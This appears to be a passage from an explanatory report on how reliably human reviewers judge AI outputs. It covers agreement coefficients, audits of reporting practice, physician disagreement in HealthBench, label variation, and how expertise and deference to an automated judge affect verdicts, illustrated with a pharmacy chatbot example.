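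The researchers tested the AI model's extraction against settled human codes for 41 papers. The model's alpha against those codes was 0.606, while the people's alpha with one another was 0.585. The model therefore agreed with the settled codes about as well as people agreed with one another, which was not very well. Human agreement was lower on recruitment, expertise and guidelines, all of which are in the figures above. The test papers were also the easier ones, because the researchers started with 61 and dropped those whose tasks they could not count reliably or found too complex. Extraction errors could change the exact percentages, but they are unlikely to explain why authors mention recruitment almost five times as often as training.

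### Caban's survey of agent evaluations

Caban surveyed a narrower field, the evaluation of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as booking a flight. The survey covers 55 papers from 2022 to 2026 and sorts them by whether agreement was measured with a coefficient that fits the review's design.

| What the authors reported | Papers |
|---|---|
| No recognised agreement statistic | 26 |
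| A coefficient unsuited to the design | 11 |
| Percent agreement only | 5 |
| A suitable coefficient without a threshold or rationale | 2 |
| A suitable coefficient with both | 11 |

The first four rows total 44 papers, or 80%. Caban describes the 26 papers in the first row as those with no chance-corrected statistic, but the five that report only percent agreement also lack one, which brings the count to 31.

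These figures do not show how common the problems are in the field, as Caban acknowledges. Caban chose the papers to cover nine categories, three of which were defined by the practice Caban expected to find. One category consisted of 11 papers known to report formal agreement, and it supplied nine of the 11 correct cases. Only two of the other 44 papers were correct. If Caban had included 22 papers from that category instead of 11, with the same success rate, the overall failure rate would have been 70%.

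The 26 papers with no statistic are also a mixed group. Nine present benchmarks that software scores automatically. Researchers can and should check such software against human judgement, but these papers had no reviewer panel and so no agreement to report. Another five, including James's guide to choosing coefficients, contain no rating study. Leaving out those five lowers the 80% to 78%, which Caban considers the more defensible figure.

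The choice of coders weakens the result further. Caban coded the papers with three AI models, from Nvidia, Google and Alibaba. The four coders agreed well on which coefficient a paper contained (alpha 0.834) but less well on whether it suited the design (0.536). All four followed rules that Caban had written, so even high agreement would show only that the rules are clear enough to follow. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations that the models gave as evidence did not appear in the papers.

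This barely weakens the count of missing statistics, since anyone can check Caban's published codes against the papers. Still, it can be hard to tell whether a paper reports agreement. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), an earlier audit of machine-learning papers, had five people examine each paper. In the first round, all the coders gave the same answer for only 79.2% of papers when asked whether agreement was reported.

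The 80% figure depends much more on Caban's judgement. The four coders' failure rates ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%, and specialists do not all accept the rules. Caban counts averaging Cohen's kappa over every pair in a larger panel as an error, but Klie and colleagues consider pairwise figures valid and only recommend adding a coefficient for the whole group.

Five papers applied an unweighted kappa to an ordered scale, which is one of the less disputed misuses. In one of them, a 2022 study of attempts to provoke harmful answers from AI models, Ganguli and colleagues reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32 for scores on a five-point scale. The calculation may be correct, but a reader can't tell whether reviewers usually differed by one point or often chose opposite ends of the scale, because either could produce that value. A coefficient that gives more weight to larger differences would have helped.

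Four papers applied agreement coefficients to repeated runs of a single AI model. The results measure how consistently the model repeats its own verdicts, but not whether another judge would reach them.

Other evaluations report only percent agreement. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained on people's preferences between outputs, reports agreement of 72–77% among its contractors. If they were choosing between two outputs, random choices would have agreed half the time, and the chance-corrected values would be only about 0.44 to 0.54.

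The 55 papers include Kunilovskaya and colleagues' audit. Caban coded its reporting as incomplete because it described an alpha of 0.585 as "decent" without citing any convention. Caban's own alpha for judging suitability was below 0.585. Part of the difficulty in both audits probably arises because the papers often describe their procedures so vaguely that careful readers disagree about what was done.

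### Repeat ratings and the causes of disagreement

Harvey and colleagues studied what happens in annotation projects before anyone writes the paper. They reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, dating from 1972 to 2026, and interviewed 10 researchers in North America who had worked on such projects. Ten interviews can't show how common a practice is, but they reveal decisions that papers rarely report.

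One interviewee's team coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. To raise agreement, the team coded longer stretches of text instead of single sentences. As a result, a stereotype that came up three times in one exchange counted only once, although repetition may well affect listeners. Someone who saw only the final agreement coefficient would not know that the team had given up information to raise it. Eight of the ten interviewees also looked through a sample of finished labels to see whether they seemed right, but did not document these checks. This suggests that some projects are more careful than their papers indicate.

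Researchers do seem to rarely check *test-retest reliability*, the agreement between one reviewer's scores for the same item on two occasions. Harvey and colleagues cite a count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the field's main archive reported measuring it. That share, 0.07%, exaggerates the neglect because many of those papers involve no human judgement. But even if all 56 were among the 1,603 annotation papers in Kunilovskaya and colleagues' audit, the share would be only 3.5%.

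Repeat ratings are useful partly because they help to find the cause of a problem, and different causes need different remedies. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources, illustrated here with the pharmacy chain:

| Source | What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The reviewer does not follow the instructions | A tired reviewer skips the check for missing warnings | Retrain the reviewer, give feedback or remove them |
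| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the case | The rubric has no rule about pregnancy | Improve the instructions or the categories |
| Impossibility | The item lacks the necessary information | The log cut off half of the question | Repair the data or drop the item |
| Subjectivity | The verdict depends on personal values or beliefs | Reviewers differ on whether a blunt answer is impolite | Improve the instructions or the categories |
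| Identity | The reviewer is not the kind of person the task calls for | A reviewer submits a chatbot's verdicts as their own | Remove the reviewer |

An organisation can separate some of these causes with little extra work. If reviewers can mark an item as impossible to judge, the organisation is less likely to mistake defective items for gaps in the rubric. Harvey and colleagues also suggest using repeat ratings to tell subjectivity from ambiguity. A reviewer who disagrees with colleagues but gives the same item the same verdict twice probably holds a settled view, whereas one who switches may be guessing at an unclear rule. This test can mislead, because a reviewer may fill a gap in the rubric with a private rule and apply it consistently.

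Misjudging the cause of low agreement can be unfair to annotators and leave the problem unfixed. Harvey and colleagues describe research by Zhang and colleagues on managers who treated all low agreement as error, rejected many annotators' work and declined to pay them. If the instructions were unclear, the next group of annotators would have disagreed too.

### What a stranger needs in order to check a review

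These audits and guides give largely the same advice on reporting. Readers need to know who the reviewers were, what expertise and training they had, and how the organisation chose them. James adds pay and time limits, since tight deadlines can lead reviewers to take the same shortcuts and so agree for the wrong reasons. Readers also need the rubric and a definition of an item, because nobody can repeat the review without them.

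The report should then state how many people judged each item and whether they were the same people throughout, since the choice of coefficient depends on both. It should also name the coefficient, explain why it was chosen and give a confidence interval. Caban's best example is WebArena Verified, a corrected version of a test for AI agents that use websites. Fixed pairs of people labeled the test's tasks, and the second person in each pair could not see the first one's labels. WebArena Verified reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.81 to 0.85, and a separate value for each website. The labels concerned the quality of the tasks, so the kappa does not measure how reliably people can judge the agents' performance.

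Readers also need to know which items and which reviewers' verdicts the organisation excluded, and why. If the pharmacy chain had dropped its 20 split answers as too unclear to count, agreement would have risen from 90% to 100%, and the unsafe rate would have fallen from 6% to 3.3%. In Klie and colleagues' sample, 29 papers described filtering their data by agreement.

The last item is how the organisation settled disagreements between reviewers. Thomas and colleagues criticise the common statement that coders discussed their disagreements until kappa reached a set threshold. It doesn't show whether the coders found a gap in the rubric or one of them gave in. Readers need to know how much the coders agreed before the discussion, who made the final decision (by name or role), and why. Klie and colleagues recommend publishing each annotator's original labels alongside the final ones, so that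 others can redo the calculations and study the disagreements.

Authors have some reason to withhold this information. Interviewees told Harvey and colleagues that they often needed high agreement for others to accept their data, even when they doubted that agreement showed quality. Thomas and colleagues therefore ask journal reviewers not to penalise low agreement automatically if the authors explain it well.

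For the January review, the pharmacy chain's full account could still be short:

> We drew 200 answers at random from January's conversations and excluded none. Two shop assistants, whom we trained for one afternoon, judged every answer separately with the attached rubric. They agreed on 180 answers (alpha 0.32, 95% interval about 0.10 to 0.55). A senior pharmacist ruled on the other 20 and found 6 of them unsafe. In total, 12 answers were unsafe, or 6% (95% interval about 3% to 10%).

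This is less impressive than the claim that human reviewers found 94% of answers safe, but a challenger could see from it that no pharmacist had read the 174 answers that both assistants passed, and could ask one to recheck them. Those answers include the dangerous one about paracetamol.

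## Why qualified reviewers disagree, and whether disagreement is error

If the pharmacy chain had used two pharmacists instead of two shop assistants, they would probably have caught the paracetamol answer. They might still have disagreed about other answers, as qualified people often do. Some of the best evidence comes from HealthBench, a set of test conversations about health that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians judged chatbots' responses against written criteria covering matters such as emergency referrals and the handling of uncertainty.

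*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. In each case, physicians judged whether a response met one criterion. They disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They answered "met" 77% of the time, and two random verdicts at that rate would differ about 35% of the time, so chance-corrected agreement was only about 0.37.

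### Where the variation in verdicts comes from

Variance decomposition divides the variation in a set of verdicts among its possible sources. If each "met" counts as 1 and each "not met" as 0, the variance is the average squared distance of these scores from their mean. Much of it would come from differences between physicians if some said "met" far more often than others on similar cases, or from differences between criteria if responses met some criteria far more often than others. The residual is the variance that neither explains.

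| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The rate of "met" verdicts had a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of about 7 percentage points across physicians and about 17 across criteria. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlier physicians, the share of split cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Severity, a reviewer's steady tendency to score lower or higher than others, explains very little of the disagreement here.

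The 81.8% residual includes both disagreement and real differences between good and bad responses, because the statistical model has no term for the individual case. A rough estimate of the disagreement starts from the variance within a case, which for yes-or-no verdicts is half the rate at which two verdicts on it differ. That rate is about 22%, which gives a variance of 0.11, or about 61% of the total. Subtracting the 2.4% for severity leaves about 58% as disagreement over particular cases. The rest of the residual, about 23% of the total variance, is differences in quality that the physicians agreed on.

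*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, separates such case-by-case disagreement into pattern noise and occasion noise. Pattern noise is a stable personal reaction, as when one physician always worries about a particular symptom. Occasion noise is variation within one person, who might grade the same case differently on another day. No physician in the data graded the same case twice, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 58% comes from each.

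Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for features that predict when physicians will split, mostly without success. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they split, and none of 300 comparisons between medical specialties showed a reliable difference. They then trained a model on simple features, such as response length and the wording of the criterion. Given one split case and one unanimous case, it identified the split one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

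### Missing information and medical ambiguity

Missing information made a clear difference to reviewer agreement. In a separate exercise, physicians labelled some of HealthBench's prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Share split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

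The chance that reviewers disagreed was 28.0% when information was missing and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. The odds of disagreement, meaning the chance of disagreement divided by the chance of agreement, were 0.39 (0.280 / 0.720) and 0.15 (0.132 / 0.868), a ratio of 2.55. Real medical ambiguity had no detectable effect on disagreement, with an odds ratio of 1.01.

One possible explanation for the second result is that physicians who know the evidence is mixed can easily agree that a response should say so. When a prompt leaves out the patient's age or other medicines, each physician has to make assumptions about them, and those assumptions may differ. Two pharmacists could disagree for the same reason about the customer who doesn't mention whether she is pregnant.

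The uncertainty categories explain only about 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians split, and Borgohain and Mariathas expect most disagreement to remain even with better prompts. Completing the prompts could still be worthwhile. If it brought the 28.0% down to 13.2%, the share of split cases in this subset would fall by almost a third, from about 19% to 13%. That is a best case, because the study compared different prompts rather than testing the same prompts with the missing facts added.

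The study is also limited because 94.1% of its cases had exactly two graders, so nearly every split is a tie. Two verdicts per case also can't show how disagreement is distributed across cases. The 22.5% disagreement rate could arise if every case divided physicians 87 to 13, perhaps because anyone can make a mistake, or if 45% of cases divided the profession evenly and the rest divided nobody. The first situation calls for a second opinion, while the second suggests that there may be no settled answer to find.

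Physicians did not agree detectably more when they judged cases in their own specialty. However, Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they received, and the inferred specialty covered only about 42% of those cases on average, so they could easily have missed a real benefit of specialist knowledge. Every grader was a physician, so the study did not test how laypeople would have done.

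### Agreement depends on the outputs

Reviewers agree most on outputs that are plainly good or plainly bad. In HealthBench, physicians split on only 1.9% of cases in the group with the highest pass rates, but on 38.5% in the group with pass rates below one half. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because the pass rates come from the same verdicts as the splits, and a case that nearly everyone passes can show little disagreement. The pattern weakened but did not disappear when Borgohain and Mariathas left each case out of its own quality score. They also cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' diagnoses were concordant 75.3% of the time overall but only 48% for atypia, a borderline finding.

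*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) found the same with ordinary conversations. Five people compared each AI-written reply with one by a professional writer, and their average kappa was 0.33. The researchers added random replies and rephrased versions of the writers' replies as controls. Agreement was highest on these controls, which were the worst and best replies in the set.

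Reviewers may agree less as AI systems improve, because better systems make fewer obvious mistakes. Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) suggest this explanation for their results on Persian idioms in *FFE-HALLU*. They asked six AI models for Persian equivalents of English idioms, and two native speakers labelled each output as correct, a real idiom with the wrong meaning, or an invented idiom.

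| Model | Correct | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 90.2% | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.0% | 91.2% | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.0% | 92.2% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.5% | 88.1% | 0.77 |
| Gemma3-27B | 15.0% | 89.1% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.5% | 95.9% | 0.58 |

The raw percentages fit the explanation only loosely. Agreement was highest for Qwen, the weakest model, whose inventions were easy to spot, and lower for the two best models. But it was lowest for DeepSeek-V3, which came fourth. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was instead lowest for Qwen. About 94% of Qwen's outputs were inventions, so random labels in the same proportions would have matched about 89% of the time, compared with about 50% for GPT-4.1.

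An agreement figure depends on the reviewers, the rubric and the outputs. If agreement is lower for a company's new chatbot than for its old one, the reviewers may be equally careful but the new outputs harder to judge. An organisation should give two groups of reviewers the same outputs if it wants to compare the groups, and report agreement separately for each system if it wants to compare systems.

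Pooling easy and difficult outputs can make a weak review look strong. In the batch of 200 chatbot answers with a kappa of 0.29, the reviewers both marked only 4 answers unsafe and disagreed on 16. If the pharmacy chain added 50 obviously dangerous answers and both reviewers marked them all unsafe, kappa for the 250 answers would be 0.83, although the reviewers would be no better at judging the chatbot's real answers.

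### The case for reducing disagreement

A customer who asks whether two medicines are safe together needs the same answer whichever pharmacist checked it. This supports the view that disagreement is noise. If two qualified reviewers apply the same rubric to the same answer and reach opposite verdicts, at least one customer in a similar position will get the wrong treatment, even if both verdicts are called valid perspectives. Accepting both verdicts also gives careless reviewers an excuse, because a verdict from someone who did not read the answer looks the same in the data as a sincere minority opinion.

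On this view, each disagreement points to something the organisation can fix. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) favour keeping some disagreement but accept that every labelling task contains errors from inattention and unclear instructions. They recommend practice rounds, tasks short enough not to tire people, and a pilot study, after which researchers should check whether clearer instructions would have prevented the disagreements. HealthBench's result on missing context supports this approach, since physicians disagreed most where somebody could have supplied more information.

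There is less evidence that rewriting the rubric would help. In HealthBench, criteria with more value-laden wording split reviewers more often, but wording and length together explained only 1.2% of the variation. Rewriting the worst criteria to resemble the best would probably change little. But all 34 criteria came from the same project, so the data cannot show what a far more detailed rubric would achieve.

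A more detailed rubric can also raise agreement by changing what reviewers measure. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were and worked hard to reach high agreement. Their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights. The coders applied the definition consistently, but few viewers would have recognised it as a definition of violence.

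### The case for keeping it

Several researchers argue that some disagreement reveals something about the item or the reviewers. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty rejected the assumption that every item has one true label. They attributed disagreement to ambiguous content, vague guidelines and differences between annotators. Valerio Basile and colleagues later argued that evaluations should model disagreement instead of forcing a consensus. In 2022, Barbara Plank named the idea "human label variation". *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) summarises Plank's position as the view that such variation reflects real differences of interpretation.

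Much of the support for this argument comes from safety ratings, because a majority vote can hide the views of the people most affected. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to rate how harmful they found AI-generated images. They recruited similar numbers of people from 30 groups defined by combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and collected at least 20 ratings for each of 1,000 images. The ratings' reliability was only 0.24.

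Some of the disagreement was associated with raters' gender, race and age. The probability that a woman would give a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a White rater, but only 0.503 between the youngest and oldest groups. All of these differences were statistically significant, so a panel drawn mostly from one group would have given slightly but systematically different safety ratings.

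The differences are also small, which weakens the idea that group membership explains the disagreement. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.04 for women, so they agreed with one another hardly more than with men. It was higher for some narrower groups, reaching 1.39 for the youngest Black raters. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* cites a warning that demographics do not fully explain individual variation, and these results support it. Reliability was low, at 0.24, partly because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately chose images on which earlier raters had disagreed.

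The main difficulty for this position is telling a reasonable minority view from a mistake. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes VariErr, a dataset that addresses this by including annotators' reasons. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. They then judged whether all 1,933 labels and explanations were valid. If nobody accepts a label after reading the reason for it, the label is probably an error. If others accept it, the item probably has more than one reasonable reading.

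This procedure would suit the 20 answers on which the two shop assistants split in the pharmacy chain's January review. One reviewer might explain that an answer is unsafe because it omits a warning about alcohol, and the other might admit to having overlooked the omission. If both still defend their verdicts, the senior pharmacist knows that either the rubric needs a rule or the answer is borderline. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement in text coding to ambiguity in the text or in the codebook. A better codebook can remove only the second kind.

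### Scoring a system against a distribution of answers

Researchers who keep reviewers' disagreements in their data need a way to score AI systems without a single correct label. One method is to compare a system's prediction with the share of people who chose each answer. Leonardelli and colleagues ran a competition in 2025 that used this method. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets each. In the largest dataset, an average of five people had judged whether each reply on Twitter or Reddit was ironic.

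Suppose three of the five call a reply ironic, and a system predicts that 80% of people would. The system's prediction matches the majority label but is 20 percentage points above the actual 60%. The competition added the errors for both labels, so this prediction would have a distance of 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40, where 0 is a perfect prediction.

The best systems had an average distance of about 0.42 on the irony data, an error of 21 points. A baseline that made the same prediction for every reply had a distance of 0.518, or 26 points. The improvement is modest, but five people are too few to measure a distribution well. If 60% of all readers would call a reply ironic, the share in a random group of five would differ from 60% by about 17 points on average, so even a system that correctly predicted 60% would appear to be wrong by that much.

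In a second task, systems had to predict each person's answers. On irony, only the winning team reliably beat a baseline that always gave the most common label, with an error rate of 28.9% against 31.6%. That team found that examples of a person's earlier answers helped a great deal and that demographic details had a negligible effect, although another team did benefit from nationality and ethnicity. The test included only people whose answers the systems had already seen in training, so it did not measure whether the systems can predict the answers of new people.

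The distribution of verdicts can mislead if each reviewer may give only one. Suppose 60% of reviewers mark an answer safe and 40% mark it unsafe. It could be that 60% are sure the answer is safe and 40% are sure it is not. But the same split could arise if 20% are sure it is safe and the other 80% find both verdicts reasonable and choose at random, in which case no reviewer firmly believes the answer is unsafe.

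*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how to choose an automated judge, an AI model that scores the outputs of AI systems, when a rater may find more than one answer reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and eight models, choosing a judge by its agreement with raters who had to pick a single answer sometimes led to one that performed up to 30% worse than the judge selected by the researchers' own method, which counts every answer a rater finds reasonable. The researchers had no data from people on all the answers they found reasonable, so they modelled it under a range of assumptions, and the exact loss in practice is uncertain.

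Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option and telling reviewers to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Where that is impossible, reviewers can mark every answer they consider reasonable. An organisation that has already collected single answers can ask reviewers for both a single answer and every reasonable answer on a small sample. In the researchers' simulations, 100 items were enough to recover most of the benefit. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) gave a similar option to students labelling emotional and evaluative language in TED talks. The students could mark a sentence as ambiguous if more than one category applied. These marks also help researchers see which categories people find hard to separate.

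### Which questions have one answer

Kraus and Kroll adopt an older scheme that sorts questions by how much they depend on the person who answers. Applied to the pharmacy chain, it looks like this:

| Kind of question | Example | Likely meaning of a split |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest: the answer is visible on the surface | Does the chatbot state a maximum daily dose? | Someone made a mistake |
| Latent pattern: a rubric can define the answer, but some cases stay doubtful | Does the chatbot omit a warning that a pharmacist would give? | A mistake, a gap in the rubric or a borderline case |
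| Latent projective: the answer depends on personal experience and beliefs | Is the chatbot's tone disrespectful? | People differ, though some may also have made mistakes |

Disagreement is noise for manifest questions and largely information for projective ones. Kraus and Kroll would also preserve it for pattern questions, but this seems too generous when the question is about physical harm. Two pharmacists may both have reasons for disagreeing about a missing warning, but the facts about the drug do not depend on their beliefs. The chain should first supply missing context, correct mistakes and close gaps in the rubric. Any disagreement that remains among qualified people is worth reporting as uncertainty.

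For projective questions, a review can be useful even when agreement between individuals is low. Kraus and Kroll had to choose between two filters meant to keep controversial questions away from a company's chatbot. They asked 80 people who resembled the chatbot's users about 50 questions on which the filters disagreed. Alpha was only 0.21, but each question received about 16 answers. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of 16 answers would have a reliability of roughly 0.81, so the averages were a reasonable guide to users' opinions. Most of the averages favoured the stricter filter, and Kraus and Kroll chose it for that reason.

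The two aims also require different budgets. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) contrasts methods that try to recover a hidden true label with methods that try to match how a particular group of people answered. It cites work showing that, under certain assumptions, researchers with a large budget who are comparing two systems should label more items rather than relabel the same ones. But researchers who want to know how opinion divides on each item must collect many answers per item.

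### What to report when there is no single answer

When a question has no single answer, an organisation can defend its review only by showing that the distribution of answers is reliable, meaning that another group from the same population would divide in about the same way. It can check this with a second panel. The report must therefore name the population and explain how the reviewers were recruited from it. For example, "Reviewers found the tone acceptable" means little if all the reviewers were employees of the company.

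The report should also give the number of people asked and the share who chose each answer, including "maybe" or "unsure", because a majority verdict alone doesn't show how many people disagreed or how uncertain the estimate is. If 26 out of 40 customers find a reply too blunt, the share is 65%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 78%.

Readers also need to know how the organisation dealt with mistakes. Otherwise it could pass off careless ratings as differences of opinion, or dismiss opinions it dislikes by calling them poor work. Rastogi and colleagues used attention checks to find low-quality raters. They excluded those raters' answers from the main results but kept them in the published dataset, so anyone can check whether the exclusions changed the results.

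An organisation that has to act on each output also needs a rule for turning divided verdicts into a decision. The pharmacy chain might block an answer if at least one in five pharmacists would object to it. This threshold depends on how the chain weighs harm to a customer against the harm of withholding good advice, so the verdicts alone cannot determine it. Guerdan and colleagues leave such choices to whoever uses the ratings. The chain should state its threshold, say who chose it, and show how a different one would change the result. If it would block 12% of answers at one in five but only 3% at one in two, a regulator could see that fewer than half of the pharmacists would object to most of the blocked answers.

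## Experiments on whether expertise changes the verdict

If the pharmacy chain replaced its two shop assistants with pharmacists, the pharmacists might reach the same conclusion about the chatbot with fewer random mistakes, or they might reach a different conclusion. Hiring more shop assistants could also reduce random mistakes, but not a mistake they all share, such as the one about paracetamol.

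"Expert" can also mean at least three things. A pharmacist has *field knowledge*, such as which drugs interact. *Rubric skill* is practice in applying the written criteria, which a well-trained shop assistant may have even if a pharmacist does not. *Lived knowledge* is familiarity with the users or the language concerned, such as knowing how a worried parent would read an answer. Many experiments compare groups that differ in more than one of these.

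### Near-experts and deep experts

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, varied field knowledge while keeping mostly the same reviewers. They studied AI systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports with citations. An automated judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each report on four measures:

- answer recall, the share of the necessary points that the report covers
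- answer relevance, the share of its paragraphs that address the question
- citation precision, the share of its citations that support the claims they are attached to
- citation recall, the share of its claims that the citations fully support.

The researchers hired four computer scientists and one mathematician, each with a master's degree or doctorate. For the near-expert condition, the four computer scientists sorted existing questions by whether each fell within, near or outside their expertise. Each then judged reports on five questions, preferably ones within their expertise. For the deep-expert condition, all five wrote five new questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and judged the reports that answered them. "Near" and "deep" therefore describe how well a person knew a question's topic, and the near-experts were not laypeople.

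Reviewers judged three reports for each question, which took about 90 minutes and gave three pairs to compare. This produced 60 pairs for the near-experts and 75 for the deep experts. The researchers counted how often the reviewer and the automated judge preferred the same report or both called a tie. They also calculated a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores give the same order and 0 when they are unrelated.

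| Measure | Agreement, near-experts | Agreement, deep experts | Correlation, near-experts | Correlation, deep experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Answer recall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Citation precision | 50.0% | 50.7% | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Citation recall | 63.3% | 53.3% | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Average of the four | 66.7% | 58.7% | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude from the rise on answer relevance that judging relevance is highly sensitive to expertise. Agreement on citation recall fell by 10 points, perhaps because people who know the literature have more specific expectations about how a claim should be supported. The automated judge correlated less with deep experts than with near-experts on every measure, including relevance, so the researchers think it resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert. *Large Language Models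 for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) cites a similar result from a test of 11 models on 20 language tasks, in which the models' ratings tracked those of non-experts more closely than those of experts. If this pattern is general, a company that checks its automated judge against less expert reviewers will tend to find higher agreement than it would with experts.

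The evidence from this experiment is weak, however. Agreement rose from 43.3% (26 of 60 pairs) to 54.7% (41 of 75), but the 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 28. The true uncertainty is probably larger because pairs from the same question are related. The researchers also had to replace one AI system, Elicit, in the deep-expert condition. Elicit's reports had caused much of the disagreement between people and the judge elsewhere in the study, so replacing it could have raised agreement by itself.

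The two conditions also used different questions, so no report received a verdict from both a near-expert and a deep expert. The experiment measures how closely each group matched the automated judge, but not whether deeper knowledge would have changed the verdict on any particular report.

### How deference can pass for agreement

In a follow-up, Hwang and colleagues selected the ten questions in each condition that people and the judge had disagreed on most. The reviewers re-examined 151 passages where they and the judge had differed about relevance. They saw the judge's answer, with its reasons where available, and could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's or call the difference subjective.

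Reviewers in both conditions kept their own answer only 15–17% of the time. Near-experts switched to the judge's answer more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. The gap was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the test treated the 151 disagreements as independent even though they came from only 20 questions and at most five people.

Hwang and colleagues consider the near-experts' behaviour reasonable because people who know less about a topic have more to learn from an explanation. Some of the switches probably corrected mistakes, but an agreement figure doesn't distinguish reviewers who gave in from those who learned something.

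Suppose two reviewers each check the same 100 chatbot answers, which an automated judge has already marked safe or unsafe. Working alone, each would disagree with the judge on 20 answers, with no overlap between the two sets. They would agree with the judge 80% of the time and with each other 60% of the time. If they read the judge's reasons first and each defers to the judge on 15 of those 20 answers, they will agree with the judge 95% of the time and with each other 90% of the time. Agreement would rise this much even if the judge was wrong about all 30 answers on which a reviewer deferred. Reviewers who know less are likely to defer more often, so the least qualified panel could produce the highest agreement.

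The agreement rates of 43.3% and 54.7% do not have this problem, because the reviewers gave those verdicts before they saw the judge's. An organisation gets the same protection if its reviewers decide before they see the AI's verdict, as Utah's physicians could. If it also plants answers for which the AI's verdict is wrong but well argued, it can count how many reviewers switch to that verdict.

### Crowd workers and professional translators

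Researchers in machine translation have compared lay and professional reviewers for years. WMT, an annual conference that runs a competition for translation systems, used to rely heavily on crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, to judge the entries. They supplied about two-thirds of the judgements in 2019, when some systems appeared to match or surpass human translators. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) questioned that result, citing earlier evidence that crowd workers tolerate subtle errors more than professional translators do.

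*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) tested whether expertise changes the verdict on translations from the 2020 competition. Crowd workers and professional translators scored the same translations on the same scale from 0 to 6 in the part of the study that best isolates the effect of the reviewers. The table shows six of the ten sources of Chinese-to-English translations.

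| Source | Crowd score (rank) | Professional score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Human translator A | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) |
| Human translator B | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) |
| VolcTrans | 5.04 (5) | 4.03 (3) |
| THUNLP | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) |
| DeepMind | 5.07 (3) | 3.97 (8) |
| Online-B | 4.83 (10) | 3.89 (10) |

The professionals ranked both human translators well above the best machine. The crowd workers ranked one of the human translators seventh, and their top choice was a system that the professionals ranked seventh. Across all ten sources, the correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.33.

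For English-to-German translations, however, the same calculation gives about 0.94, so the two groups ranked the sources almost identically. The main exception was a set of human translations that linguists had paraphrased as freely as they could. Professionals ranked it third, above every machine, and crowd workers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues think this is because crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. If they are right, hiring more crowd workers would not have helped, because they would have had the same preference. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found the same preference in crowd workers who judged translations from the 2022 competition.

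Some of the disagreement about Chinese-to-English translations is probably noise. Each passage received three professional ratings but only one crowd rating, and the crowd's scores for the ten sources differed by at most 0.28 points.

Freitag and colleagues also report a more striking contrast, between WMT's official rankings and those of professionals who marked every error in a translation. The correlation was low for English to German and negative for Chinese to English. But the two rankings came from different methods as well as different people. The professionals used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a detailed scheme that usually deducts five points for a major error and one for a minor error. The official reviewers gave each passage one overall score, and for Chinese to English they compared the passage with a human translation instead of the Chinese original.

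### What later translation evaluations changed

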